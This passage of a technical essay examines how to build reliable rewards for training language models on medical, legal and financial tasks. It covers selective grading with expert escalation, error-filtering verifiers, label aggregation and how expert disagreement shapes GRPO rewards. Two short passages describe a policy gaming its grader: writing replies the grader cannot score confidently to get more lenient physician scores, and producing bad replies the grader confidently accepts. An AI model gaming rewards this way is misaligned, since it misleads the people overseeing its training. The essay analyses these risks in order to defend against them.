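Chen and colleagues avoid many such disputes by dropping any analysis for which the sources don't support a unique answer. They would probably exclude the question about the employee working from home for a distant competitor. Dropping these analyses makes the reward more reliable, but it also means the policy isn't trained on questions that lawyers disagree about. Even the tasks they keep involve some judgement. On the SouthState task, all six models they tested reached the right conclusion, but three also attributed the rise to acquisitions. That is a fatal error under the marking scheme, though an analyst might regard it as harmless shorthand.

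Proponents can argue that the codified part is still worth automating. Among the finance answers that failed in Chen and colleagues' tests, 37.6 per cent had an error of scope or period and 32.6 per cent had an error of calculation or units. If a program checks the dates and sums, experts can spend their time on the parts that need their judgement. The rules are also easier to correct than a reward model, because a hospital that adopts a new dose range can change the two numbers in the program.

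This is a good argument for using rules as one part of a reward. A developer could make following the rules a condition for any reward, as RADO does by multiplying its scores, so that a reply with a dangerous dose scores zero however good the rest is. A rubric or a model of experts' preferences would then rank the replies that pass. But if the policy nearly always fails the condition, most groups of replies will contain only zeros and the policy will learn nothing from them, so the developer may have to start with a penalty for breaking the rules and make them an absolute condition later.

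## Reserving expert review for doubtful cases

A developer can have a grader score the answers on which tests show it to be reliable, and have experts score the rest. Supporters of this arrangement point to the shortage of experts. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that computing time can be increased as needed, but physicians' time cannot.

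Researchers applied this approach to MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical risk scores whose answer key came partly from GPT-4. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated the answers to its 1,047 test questions without seeing the key. For 887 questions, the copies agreed well enough to give a new answer. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the questions on which the old and new keys differed most. They agreed with the new key on 37 and with the old one on 10.

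Ye and colleagues also used GRPO to train two copies of a small model, one on the original answer key and one on recalculated answers. On the physicians' 50 questions, the copy trained on recalculated answers averaged 51.9 per cent late in training, compared with 38.4 per cent for the other. The gap narrowed to 8.7 points on all 887 questions, which were also marked against the recalculated answers.

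So physicians had to answer only 50 questions to show that one reward was much better than another. But only one physician answered each question, and most of these risk scores follow a published formula. The study also set aside the 160 questions on which the copies of Gemini didn't agree, which are the ones a hospital would most want a physician to see.

### Choosing which verdicts to accept

Selective grading sends doubtful cases to experts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a version in which the grader gives each verdict a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer accepts verdicts above a threshold and passes the other cases on. To set the threshold, the developer needs a target error rate and a set of human labels not used to build the grader.

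Suppose a hospital wants to reward replies to parents for being safe. Physicians label 500 replies as safe or unsafe, and the grader judges the same replies. The hospital wants at most 10 per cent of the accepted verdicts to differ from the physicians'. These are invented results:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
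| 0.95 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 15 | 6.0% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 33 | 9.4% | 12% |
| Any | 500 | 100 | 20.0% | 22% |

The upper bound allows for luck in the sample: if the true error rate were at the bound, a sample would contain so few errors only one time in ten. The hospital starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it while the bound stays below 10 per cent, so it stops at 0.90. At 0.80 the observed error rate is still under the target, but the true rate could easily be above it.

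The grader therefore scores half the replies and physicians score the other half. In a training run with 80,000 replies, physicians would still have to grade 40,000. At 5 minutes each and $100 an hour, that would cost about $333,000.

It is worth allowing for luck when setting the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested their method on people's preferences between summaries, with a target of 90 per cent agreement and 1,000 random divisions of the data. When they set GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed error rate alone, it met the target in only 47.5 per cent of the divisions. Their procedure, which allows for luck, met it in 90.8 per cent and accepted almost as many verdicts (55.7 per cent, against 57.7). It also tried two cheaper graders first and used GPT-4-turbo only when their confidence was low.

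*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less cautious rule. With a 10 per cent target, the number of errors must be at least one below a tenth of the number of replies accepted. The hospital could then use the 0.80 threshold, because a tenth of 350 is 35 and there were 33 errors. Physicians would see only 30 per cent of the replies. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of labels, so a hospital whose set happened to contain unusually few errors could exceed the target without knowing it. In the main tests, which used general chat data, the average error rate was 9.7 to 9.9 per cent.

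Both methods measure errors against people's labels, and physicians in HealthBench disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. If each of the hospital's labels came from one physician, even a perfect grader might have a measured error rate above 10 per cent. Several physicians would have to label each reply, which multiplies the cost of setting the threshold.

### Whether a grader knows when it is wrong

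These guarantees hold even with a poor confidence score, but the grader then has to pass nearly everything to the experts. The evidence on which score to use is mixed. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking the grader how confident it was gave the best-calibrated scores on students' science answers. For preferences, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one only 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They reached 72 per cent by showing the model examples of several people's choices and measuring how far its imitations of those people agreed with one another.

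To compare two answers, Badshah and colleagues ask the grader twice, with the order reversed, and average the probabilities. If the grader prefers brief A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the average is 0.7, so the disagreement lowers its confidence.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a grader that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. On chemistry answers and 406 medical items from HealthBench, its error rate fell as that probability moved away from one half. This is encouraging, but the test excluded items on which physicians were evenly split, and those are the items a hospital would most need the grader to flag as doubtful. Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench had been hard to predict from the text, so a grader may often be confident about cases that physicians dispute.

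A second automatic check can reduce the share of cases that experts review. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to another mode of evaluation before abstaining. It accepts more verdicts than a single mode does, and its error rates stayed within the target in every configuration tested. The method hasn't yet been extended to graded or subjective judgements, which most professional work requires.

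### How many expert labels a test needs

Small tests give a false sense of precision. If a grader agrees with an expert on 80 of 100 items, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 4 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 8 points, so the true agreement could plausibly be from 72 to 88 per cent. A grader with 72 per cent agreement makes more than twice as many errors as one with 88 per cent.

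Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A margin of 5 points needs about 246, and a margin of 2 points about 1,540. *AI Consilium* advises validating a grader separately on each criterion, so a rubric with eleven criteria would need about 2,700 labels for a 5-point margin on each. That work may be worthwhile, because even the best of five graders in a comparison cited by *AI Consilium* reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

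These calculations assume that the items are independent, which criteria for the same answer usually aren't. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians labelled 977 criteria from 78 cases and agreed on 74.4 per cent. The margin of error is between 2.7 points, if the criteria were all independent, and nearly 10 points, if the physicians agreed on either all or none of the criteria in each case.

### Expert and grader scores in the same group

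The selective-grading experiments measured how well graders evaluate answers. Nobody trained a policy on the resulting mixture of scores, which raises a separate problem.

Suppose four replies to a parent are equally good. A strict grader gives three of them 0.5 but can't score the fourth confidently, so it goes to a physician, who gives it 0.6. In GRPO, the fourth reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The policy learns to write replies that the grader can't score confidently, because the physician scores them more generously.

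The hospital could avoid this by sending the whole group to a physician whenever one reply is doubtful, but that quickly becomes expensive. If each reply independently has a 10 per cent chance of being doubtful, 57 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one doubtful reply. Doubtful replies probably cluster on the same prompts, which would lower that figure. The hospital could instead drop the doubtful groups, but then the policy would get no training on the questions that most need judgement.

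### Rejecting bad answers without losing good ones

Another way to save experts' time is to have the grader discard bad answers and let experts judge the rest. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for this called OSVERIFY. It caps the share of good answers the grader may reject, then tries to maximize the share of bad answers rejected (the true-negative rate).

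OSVERIFY first divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts. A model reads the whole solution and each part, and lists possible errors. A second model, the validator, examines each proposed error, usually 16 times, and each time classifies it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the solution wrong. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives. If three proposed errors get 2, 5 and 14 "serious" verdicts out of 16, the score is 14/16, or 0.875, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject the solution.

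The rationale is that checking a specific alleged error is easier than searching a long argument for errors. Nie and colleagues compared OSVERIFY with a single verdict on the whole solution and with a vote among 16 such verdicts. They also trained the validator with GRPO. The table gives true-negative rates in per cent when gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, did the checking.

| Benchmark | Cap on good solutions rejected | Single grader | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY, trained validator |
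|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.8 |
| | 5% | 0 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| | 10% | 0 | 45.5 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 0% | 0 | 60.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| | 5% | 54.4 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| | 10% | 54.4 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 0% | 0 | 29.5 | 50.4 | 57.8 |
| | 5% | 0 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
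| | 10% | 43.3 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 62.7 |

A zero means the method could meet the cap only by accepting everything. OSVERIFY beat voting in every row except the first, where both failed until the researchers trained the validator. More votes wouldn't have closed the gap, because going from 16 to 64 votes barely changed the result at the 5 per cent cap.

The researchers chose these thresholds on the test solutions, which inflates the results of every method with an adjustable threshold. In a fairer test, they set the threshold on 100 other correct solutions, aiming for the 5 per cent cap. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of 58 bad Putnam solutions and 2 of 50 good ones, while voting rejected nothing. With only 50 good solutions, though, the true share of good ones rejected could be as high as 14 per cent.

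The saving for experts depends on how common good solutions are. If p is the share that are good, FNR the share of good ones rejected and TNR the true-negative rate, then

reviews per good solution kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

With p = 0.1 and the 5 per cent results on Putnam100, an expert reads 10 solutions for each good one without filtering, 6.8 after voting and 3.8 after OSVERIFY. With p = 0.6, the expert reads 1.4 after voting and 1.2 after OSVERIFY. Filtering would therefore save little reading at a hospital whose model already writes mostly acceptable replies.

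Nie and colleagues tried the system only on mathematics, using three benchmarks, research papers and conjectures, so its performance in medicine, law and finance is unknown. One serious error makes a proof invalid, but a legal brief with a weak paragraph can still be good. Many professional answers are also bad because they omit something, such as the warning signs for a feverish child, and dividing the text into parts won't help find omissions. Checking also takes a lot of computation, about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify.

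A developer might also train directly on the rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats rejected answers as reliable bad examples but doesn't assume that accepted answers are good. This works only if most rejections are right, and limiting the share of good answers that the grader rejects doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are good, and the grader rejects 5 per cent of those and 70 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 45 good and 70 bad, so 39 per cent of the answers used as bad examples are good.

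### Correcting the average

Expert labels can also correct a grader's overall results. Prediction-powered inference, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it, takes the grader's average over many answers and subtracts its average error on a smaller set that experts have labelled:

corrected average = grader's average − average of (grader's verdict − expert's verdict).

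In the study of Chinese medical cases, the strict grader passed about 37 per cent of criteria and the residents' group passed 51 per cent. Suppose the same grader marks 10,000 new criteria and again passes 37 per cent, and physicians label another 400. If the grader's average error on those 400 is −0.14, the corrected pass rate is 0.37 + 0.14 = 0.51.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that both sets come from the same kind of answers. A bad grader just makes it less precise. The variance is roughly

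(variance of the grader's verdicts) / 10,000 + (variance of its errors) / 400.

Physicians' 400 labels alone would give a 95 per cent margin of error of 4.9 points. Adding ten thousand automatic verdicts narrows it only to 4.5 points if the grader wrongly fails 18 per cent of criteria and wrongly passes 4 per cent. If the grader wrongly failed only 4 per cent and wrongly passed 1 per cent, the margin would shrink to 2.4 points, about the same as 1,700 physician labels alone would give.

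This is a good way to find out whether a policy has really improved, but it doesn't fix the reward for an individual answer, because the correction shows that the grader fails too many answers without showing which ones. Adding 0.14 to every reward also leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. A developer could estimate separate corrections for, say, short and long answers, which would change how they rank against each other, but each group would need its own expert labels.

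### Help that can mislead the expert

A model could also make each review faster or more accurate by pointing out faults or arguing a case. The best recent experiment with doctors is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, looked at a model's answer and its cited sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

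Citations made the physicians more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The difference is very large, though it comes from a small number of cases.

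Experience doesn't fully protect experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

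These results matter more for selective grading than for ordinary use, because the expert sees the cases on which the model is least reliable. In the hospital example, the grader was wrong on 15 of its 250 confident verdicts and 85 of its 250 doubtful ones. A physician who saw its doubtful verdicts would get bad advice about a third of the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ten kinds of assistance on such doubtful cases, and warns that the kind that works best on all cases may not work best on these.

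Debate might be safer, since the reviewer sees an argument for each side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked members of the public to judge claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after a debate between two models, but fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after a conversation with a single model that argued for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised non-experts' accuracy on lesser-known scientific topics from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single advocate made no significant difference.

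Debate was less dependable when another model did the judging. In one setting that Carro and colleagues tested, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3 to 78.9. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that debate helps a weaker judge only when the critic has a usable advantage over that judge.

The people in both debate experiments were non-experts, so their gains may not carry over to a doctor who already knows the subject. The physicians in the dermatology study answered questions rather than grading someone else's answers. None of these experiments tested lawyers or financial analysts.

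Help from a model may not save experts much time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 model-written drafts and rated them about as good as their own work, but reported that this saved no significant time. They were responsible for the reports, so they still had to check everything. An expert who grades training data has less at stake and might check less, which would be faster but make misleading advice from the model more dangerous.

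### Reviewing again as the policy changes

The strongest objection to this approach is that experts must keep labelling answers for as long as training continues. The guarantees depend on new answers resembling the ones experts labelled, but training changes the answers. A threshold that was safe at the start may be too low after a thousand updates.

None of the selective-grading projects kept experts at work during a training run, so the cost of doing so here is an estimate. Resetting the hospital's threshold takes 500 labels, or about 42 hours of work and $4,200 at the same rates, assuming one physician per reply. Doing it 20 times would cost about $83,000, much less than the $333,000 for grading the doubtful half of the replies. The share of doubtful cases therefore affects the total cost more than how often the hospital updates the threshold. If only 5 per cent of replies were doubtful,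 grading them would cost $33,000.

Delay also remains a problem, because training would have to pause while physicians graded the doubtful replies in each batch. A more practical arrangement would be to train on the grader's confident verdicts, meanwhile collect expert labels for the doubtful cases, and use those labels to improve the grader before the next round. The policy would then learn about the doubtful cases later, and from the grader rather than directly from the physicians.

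Physicians also need to review some of the cases the grader is confident about. If the policy learns to produce a kind of bad reply that the grader confidently accepts, the share of doubtful cases may fall, making the system look cheaper and more reliable even as its replies get worse. Checking 100 randomly chosen confident verdicts takes about eight hours and costs around $830. That sample would reveal a rise in the error rate from 6 to 20 per cent but could easily miss a rise from 6 to 10 per cent.

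## Whether to average out expert disagreement or preserve it

When a hospital asks two physicians to judge a doubtful reply, they will often disagree, and the hospital has to turn their verdicts into one reward. It can treat the disagreement as error. On this view the reply is either safe or unsafe, so one physician must be wrong, and the hospital should work out which. The other view is that some questions have more than one defensible answer, such as whether a non-compete clause covers an employee who works from home for a distant competitor. A single label then hides the disagreement between competent people.

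Averaging is surely right for some items and preserving disagreement for others. A physician who misreads a dose has made a mistake, while two lawyers may read an unclear clause with equal care and still disagree. These cases are hard to tell apart because both produce the same data, one yes and one no.

### Finding the right verdict

The simplest way to remove error is a majority vote. If three physicians are each right 88 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 96 per cent of the time. But Borgohain and Mariathas report that 94 per cent of HealthBench's cases had exactly two physicians, so there is no majority when they disagree.

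In adjudication, experts discuss a case until they agree. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) shows two retinal photographs that doctors had graded for damage from diabetes. Every doctor gave the first photograph the lowest grade, while the grades for the second varied widely. After discussion, the doctors gave both the lowest grade. This result would be expected if the disagreement was error, but a persuasive or senior colleague could also produce it. Adjudication also takes several experts' time at once.

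The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is without an answer key and gives more weight to the reliable ones. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the model to label video clips, describes the steps. A program first estimates the right verdict on each item from the raters' labels. It then compares each rater's labels with those verdicts to estimate the rater's error rate, and uses the error rates to improve the verdicts. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

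One accurate expert can outweigh two less accurate ones. Suppose a physician who is right 90 per cent of the time says a reply is safe, two who are right 70 per cent of the time say it is unsafe, and the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand. If the reply is safe, the chance of getting these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The probability that the reply is safe is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049) = 0.62.

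The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives each rater two rates, one for good items and one for bad. This matters for strict raters, because a pass from them is much stronger evidence than a fail. If a grader passes 60 per cent of good replies and only 5 per cent of bad ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the reply is good by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, while a fail multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42. Most of the automatic graders tested against physicians were strict, and a developer could use the two rates to correct for that.

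*BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading pathology slides, used a modified Dawid-Skene model to estimate which tissues its own image reader confuses. The estimates identified the main mistakes, such as reading heart as muscle, without using the correct answers. The method assumes that each slide has a correct answer, which was true here.

### How much weighting the raters can help

Few of HealthBench's physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, but some could still be unreliable, because equally lenient physicians can differ in accuracy. Suppose half of 100 replies are safe. A physician who is right 90 per cent of the time passes 45 safe replies and 5 unsafe ones, and a physician who is right 60 per cent of the time passes 30 safe and 20 unsafe. Both pass 50 replies, but the Dawid-Skene model could still learn to give one more weight than the other.

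Physicians may also differ on particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, these differences accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the total variance, about half of what they had attributed to criteria. Estimating each physician's reliability on each criterion would be difficult, though, because the average physician gave about 327 verdicts, or fewer than ten for each of the 34 criteria.

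If all the raters are equally accurate, the model reproduces the majority vote and leaves a one-to-one tie as a tie. Two raters are also too few to estimate the model from their labels alone. Their labels provide only three independent numbers (how often both pass an item, both fail it, or only the first passes it), while the model has five unknowns: two rates for each rater and the share of good items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as raters and started the estimation from 400 human labels. HealthBench has many overlapping pairs of physicians, so the estimates may be possible there.

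A more serious problem is that the model assumes each item has a right verdict. Suppose ten doctors mark 100 items. They all agree on 80, but on the other 20, six doctors from one school of thought say yes and four from another say no. Starting from the majority verdicts, the model would estimate that the six are always right and that the four are right 80 per cent of the time. It would then assign near certainty to the majority verdict on 20 items that divide the profession 60 to 40.

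In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues modelled each medical expert separately and learned how much weight to give each one, which improved the diagnosis of retinal damage from diabetes. The result suggests that experts' reliability can differ enough to matter.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, had 11 intensive-care consultants grade the same 60 patient records on a five-point severity scale. They trained a separate classifier on each consultant's grades and tested these classifiers on 2,600 records from another dataset. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 had an F1 score of 0.254. When the vote included only consultants whose grades a classifier could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438.

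This is weaker evidence for selecting experts than it appears, because a predictable expert isn't necessarily right. A consultant who gave every patient the same grade would be perfectly predictable. The test may also have penalised the full majority vote, because a vote among many people tends to produce grades in the middle, and the test accepted only the mildest grade for patients about to leave intensive care and only the most severe for patients about to die. In a further test using hourly records, the selected consultants had a clear lead under strict cut-offs but only a slight one under looser cut-offs.

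### Keeping the disagreement in the label

A soft label is the share of experts who gave a particular verdict. If six physicians in ten pass a reply, the hard label is 1, the majority verdict, and the soft label is 0.6. A grader trained on soft labels should learn to score similar replies at about 0.6, so its score shows how divided the experts would be.

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) tested this on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. A model predicted from the facts of a case whether the court would find a violation of a particular article. The researchers trained one version on the court's decisions and another on the share of judges who voted each way. In the table, the gap is the average distance between the model's probability and the judges' actual vote, in percentage points.

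| Judges' vote | Test items | F1, hard labels | F1, soft labels | Gap, hard labels | Gap, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1,463 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 |
| Split | 112 | 53.7 | 46.2 | 41.0 | 40.7 |

Soft labels hardly brought the model closer to the judges, and its predictions of the outcome got worse. But this is a weak test of soft labels, because they were almost the same as the hard ones. Only about 7 per cent of the votes in the whole dataset were split, and in around 60 per cent of the split votes by seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented, which gives a soft label of 0.86 instead of 1.

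Xu and colleagues also tried making the model less confident about every case. The gap fell to 28.3 points on split votes but rose to 37.2 on unanimous ones. A grader has to identify which cases are disputed, and lowering its confidence across the board doesn't do that.

The right label also depends on the task. If the task is to predict the court's decision, the majority's view is correct by definition, because a four-to-three vote decides the case. But a lawyer advising a client before the hearing would want to know that three judges might disagree.

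Dermatologists who disagree about a case often give different ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The usual method gives each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, adds up the weights for each diagnosis, and keeps only the diagnosis with the highest total. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues instead generated many sets of probabilities for the diagnoses, each compatible with the dermatologists' lists, and averaged a model's score over these sets.

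In one case from Stutz and colleagues, six dermatologists were divided mainly between a hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One model's top three diagnoses included only the hemangioma, and another's included both. If hemangioma were the single label, both models would get full marks. Under one of the study's statistical methods, the first model scored 0.7 and the second scored 1. This is an advantage of keeping the disagreement, because a patient would want to hear about the possible melanoma.

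The top diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which compatible labels the researchers used. Replacing the 419 conditions with three levels of risk removed some of the uncertainty, since two dermatologists can name different conditions and still agree on how urgent the case is, but many cases remained uncertain. Asking experts what the patient should do, instead of asking for a diagnosis, may therefore avoid some disagreements.

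Single labels also become less informative as experts disagree more. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than a random labeller. If experts split 60 to 40, another expert from the same group matches the majority only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports results that fit this argument. In one dataset, dermatologists beat an AI system by 10 points when a panel of three was unanimous, and trailed it by about 1 point when all three panel members disagreed. In another, their lead shrank from 23 points to 11. The disputed cases may have been harder, but labels that barely separate dermatologists from an AI system would also be a poor guide for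 training.

The choice of labels can also change what a model learns. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), two versions of a skin-cancer tool, trained on different sets of expert labels, found the same visual patterns in only 55.5 per cent of test images. Some of that difference might have arisen even if both versions had been trained on the same labels.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

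A soft label of 0.6 doesn't show who disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps this information by training a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The developer decides what kinds of people should be on the jury. The program repeatedly draws jurors who fit that description, averages their predicted verdicts each time, and returns the median of those averages.

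Suppose 80 per cent of lawyers who act for employers would accept an answer that finds the employee in breach, but only 30 per cent of lawyers who act for employees would. A jury of six from each group gives the answer a score of 0.55. A jury of nine employers' lawyers and three employees' lawyers gives it 0.68. An ordinary average also depends on the mix of lawyers, which the laboratory sets without noticing when it hires them. Jury learning makes this choice explicit, but someone still has to justify it.

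Groups are worth modelling only if they judge differently. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when they judged cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had marked, so they could have missed a real effect. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) used a simpler form of grouping. It trained a model to predict two grades separately for each retinal photograph, one from a grading centre and one from the researchers' own procedure. The researchers could then use the centre's cheaper labels without assuming that the two sets of grades meant the same thing.

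### Accepting any defensible answer

If seven lawyers in ten say an employee is in breach, there are at least two possible explanations. All ten may think both conclusions are defensible but had to pick one. Or there may be two camps, each convinced the other is wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) suggests asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable, which would distinguish these cases.

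A laboratory could then give full marks to either conclusion if, say, at least eight in ten lawyers found it reasonable, and judge the argument by other criteria.

The method also suits valuations. In the earlier example, growth rates of 3 and 4 per cent gave values of $1.67 billion and $2 billion. Rewarding closeness to their average, about $1.83 billion, would penalise both analysts. It would be better to reward any growth rate that enough analysts consider defensible, provided the arithmetic is right. However, a generous panel may accept almost everything, which would leave the policy with little to learn.

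### What a 60 to 40 split does to a reward

Suppose ten physicians grade three replies on one criterion, whether the reply tells the parent of the feverish child when to seek urgent care. The replies are equally good in other respects. All ten physicians pass the reply that lists specific warning signs, six pass the one that says only "get help if she seems worse", and none pass the one that doesn't mention the subject.

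| Treatment of the split | Rewards (specific, vague, silent) | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1, 1, 0 | +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 |
| Soft label | 1, 0.6, 0 | +1.14, +0.16, −1.30 |
| Leave out the disputed reply | 1, none, 0 | +1.00, none, −1.00 |
| Drop the criterion | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The hard label rewards the vague reply as much as the specific one. The soft label favours the specific reply, which seems right, since every physician accepted it. Dropping the criterion makes sense only if the criterion itself is faulty, because doing so discards the physicians' unanimous judgement that saying nothing is worse than listing the signs.

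The hard label also depends on who votes. If 60 per cent of all physicians would pass the vague reply, a random panel of three would still fail it 35 per cent of the time, in which case its advantage would be −0.71 instead of +0.71. Soft labels also need several raters. Two random physicians would agree about this reply 52 per cent of the time, and a hospital that collected only two verdicts per reply would then get a label of 0 or 1 and miss the dispute.

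Soft labels make much less difference when the experts are split between two answers. If lawyers divide 60 to 40 over the employment contract, the soft rewards are 0.6 for "in breach" and 0.4 for "not in breach". In GRPO, a group that contains only these two rewards produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Dr. GRPO would make smaller updates, but in the same direction. Either way, the policy gets the most reward by always answering "in breach", so training removes the disagreement from the policy even though the grader preserved it.

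In a longer rubric, the soft label does make the disputed point matter less. If the conclusion is worth 5 points, the difference between the two answers falls from 5 points to 1, so a 3-point criterion for the quality of the argument can outweigh it. But a developer who wants the policy to tell clients that lawyers disagree has to reward that directly, with a criterion such as "explains that both readings are arguable". HealthBench's results on medically unsettled questions suggest that experts could apply such a criterion consistently.

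### Spotting disputed items in advance

Collecting ten opinions on every item would be too expensive, so it would help to predict which items need them. Simple text features predicted this poorly in HealthBench (AUC 0.58), but Raghu and colleagues reached 0.78 on retinal photographs. The tasks are very different. Doctors grade a photograph on a fixed five-grade scale, and its difficulty may be visible in the image, whereas a dispute in HealthBench may be about how one sentence in a reply relates to one criterion.

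Suppose 225 of 1,000 items are disputed and experts can take a second look at 250. A random choice would include about 56 disputed items. If each predictor's scores for disputed and undisputed items follow bell curves of equal width, the predictor with an AUC of 0.58 would find about 73 disputed items, and the one with an AUC of 0.78 would find about 123 but still miss nearly half.

Raghu and colleagues got their best result by training a model to predict disagreement directly. Predicting the grades and measuring how spread out the predictions are reached 0.77 at best. The two approaches differ when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose an image is equally likely to come from two kinds of patient, and doctors who see the medical history always give one kind grade 1 and the other grade 3. A grade-predicting model given only the image would give each grade a 50% chance, which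 looks like disagreement even though the doctors agree about every patient. A model trained on the disagreements themselves would learn to predict no disagreement.

Other models' mistakes may help identify items on which experts will disagree. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists were less accurate and agreed less on images that AI models had misclassified. But a developer needs the right answer to know that a model has misclassified something, and for new items the experts are supposed to supply that answer. In law, the model that Xu and colleagues trained did worse on split votes than on unanimous ones, but how difficult a split case was for the model had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how evenly the judges had divided.

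### What evidence would decide between the views

Asking the same experts to judge the same items again would show how much of their disagreement comes from individual inconsistency. Raghu and colleagues cite a tuberculosis study in which radiologists disagreed with each other 25 per cent of the time and with themselves 20 per cent. Individual inconsistency would therefore account for most of the disagreement between them. If the same were true of HealthBench's physicians, it would be right to average out most of their disagreements.

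Another test is to supply the missing context. Two dermatologists who looked at the most uncertain cases in the study by Stutz and colleagues blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little on mistakes. Stutz and colleagues call this uncertainty "inherent", whereas Borgohain and Mariathas call missing context "reducible". Both can be right, because a doctor in a clinic can get more information by examining the patient, while someone who has only a blurred photograph cannot.

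A hospital could run this test cheaply by taking prompts that lack context, adding the missing facts to half of them, and having pairs of physicians mark replies to both halves. The unchanged half is a control, because verdicts may shift on a second marking anyway. About 110 items in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 28 to 13 per cent, roughly the difference between HealthBench's prompts with missing context and those without uncertainty. If the added facts reduced disagreement, the hospital should rewrite its prompts before paying for soft labels or juries.

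Separate panels of experts could each discuss any disputes that remain. If the panels independently reached the same verdict, that would be good evidence that a right one exists. If the members of each panel agreed with one another but the panels reached different verdicts, the result of adjudication would only reflect who was on the panel.

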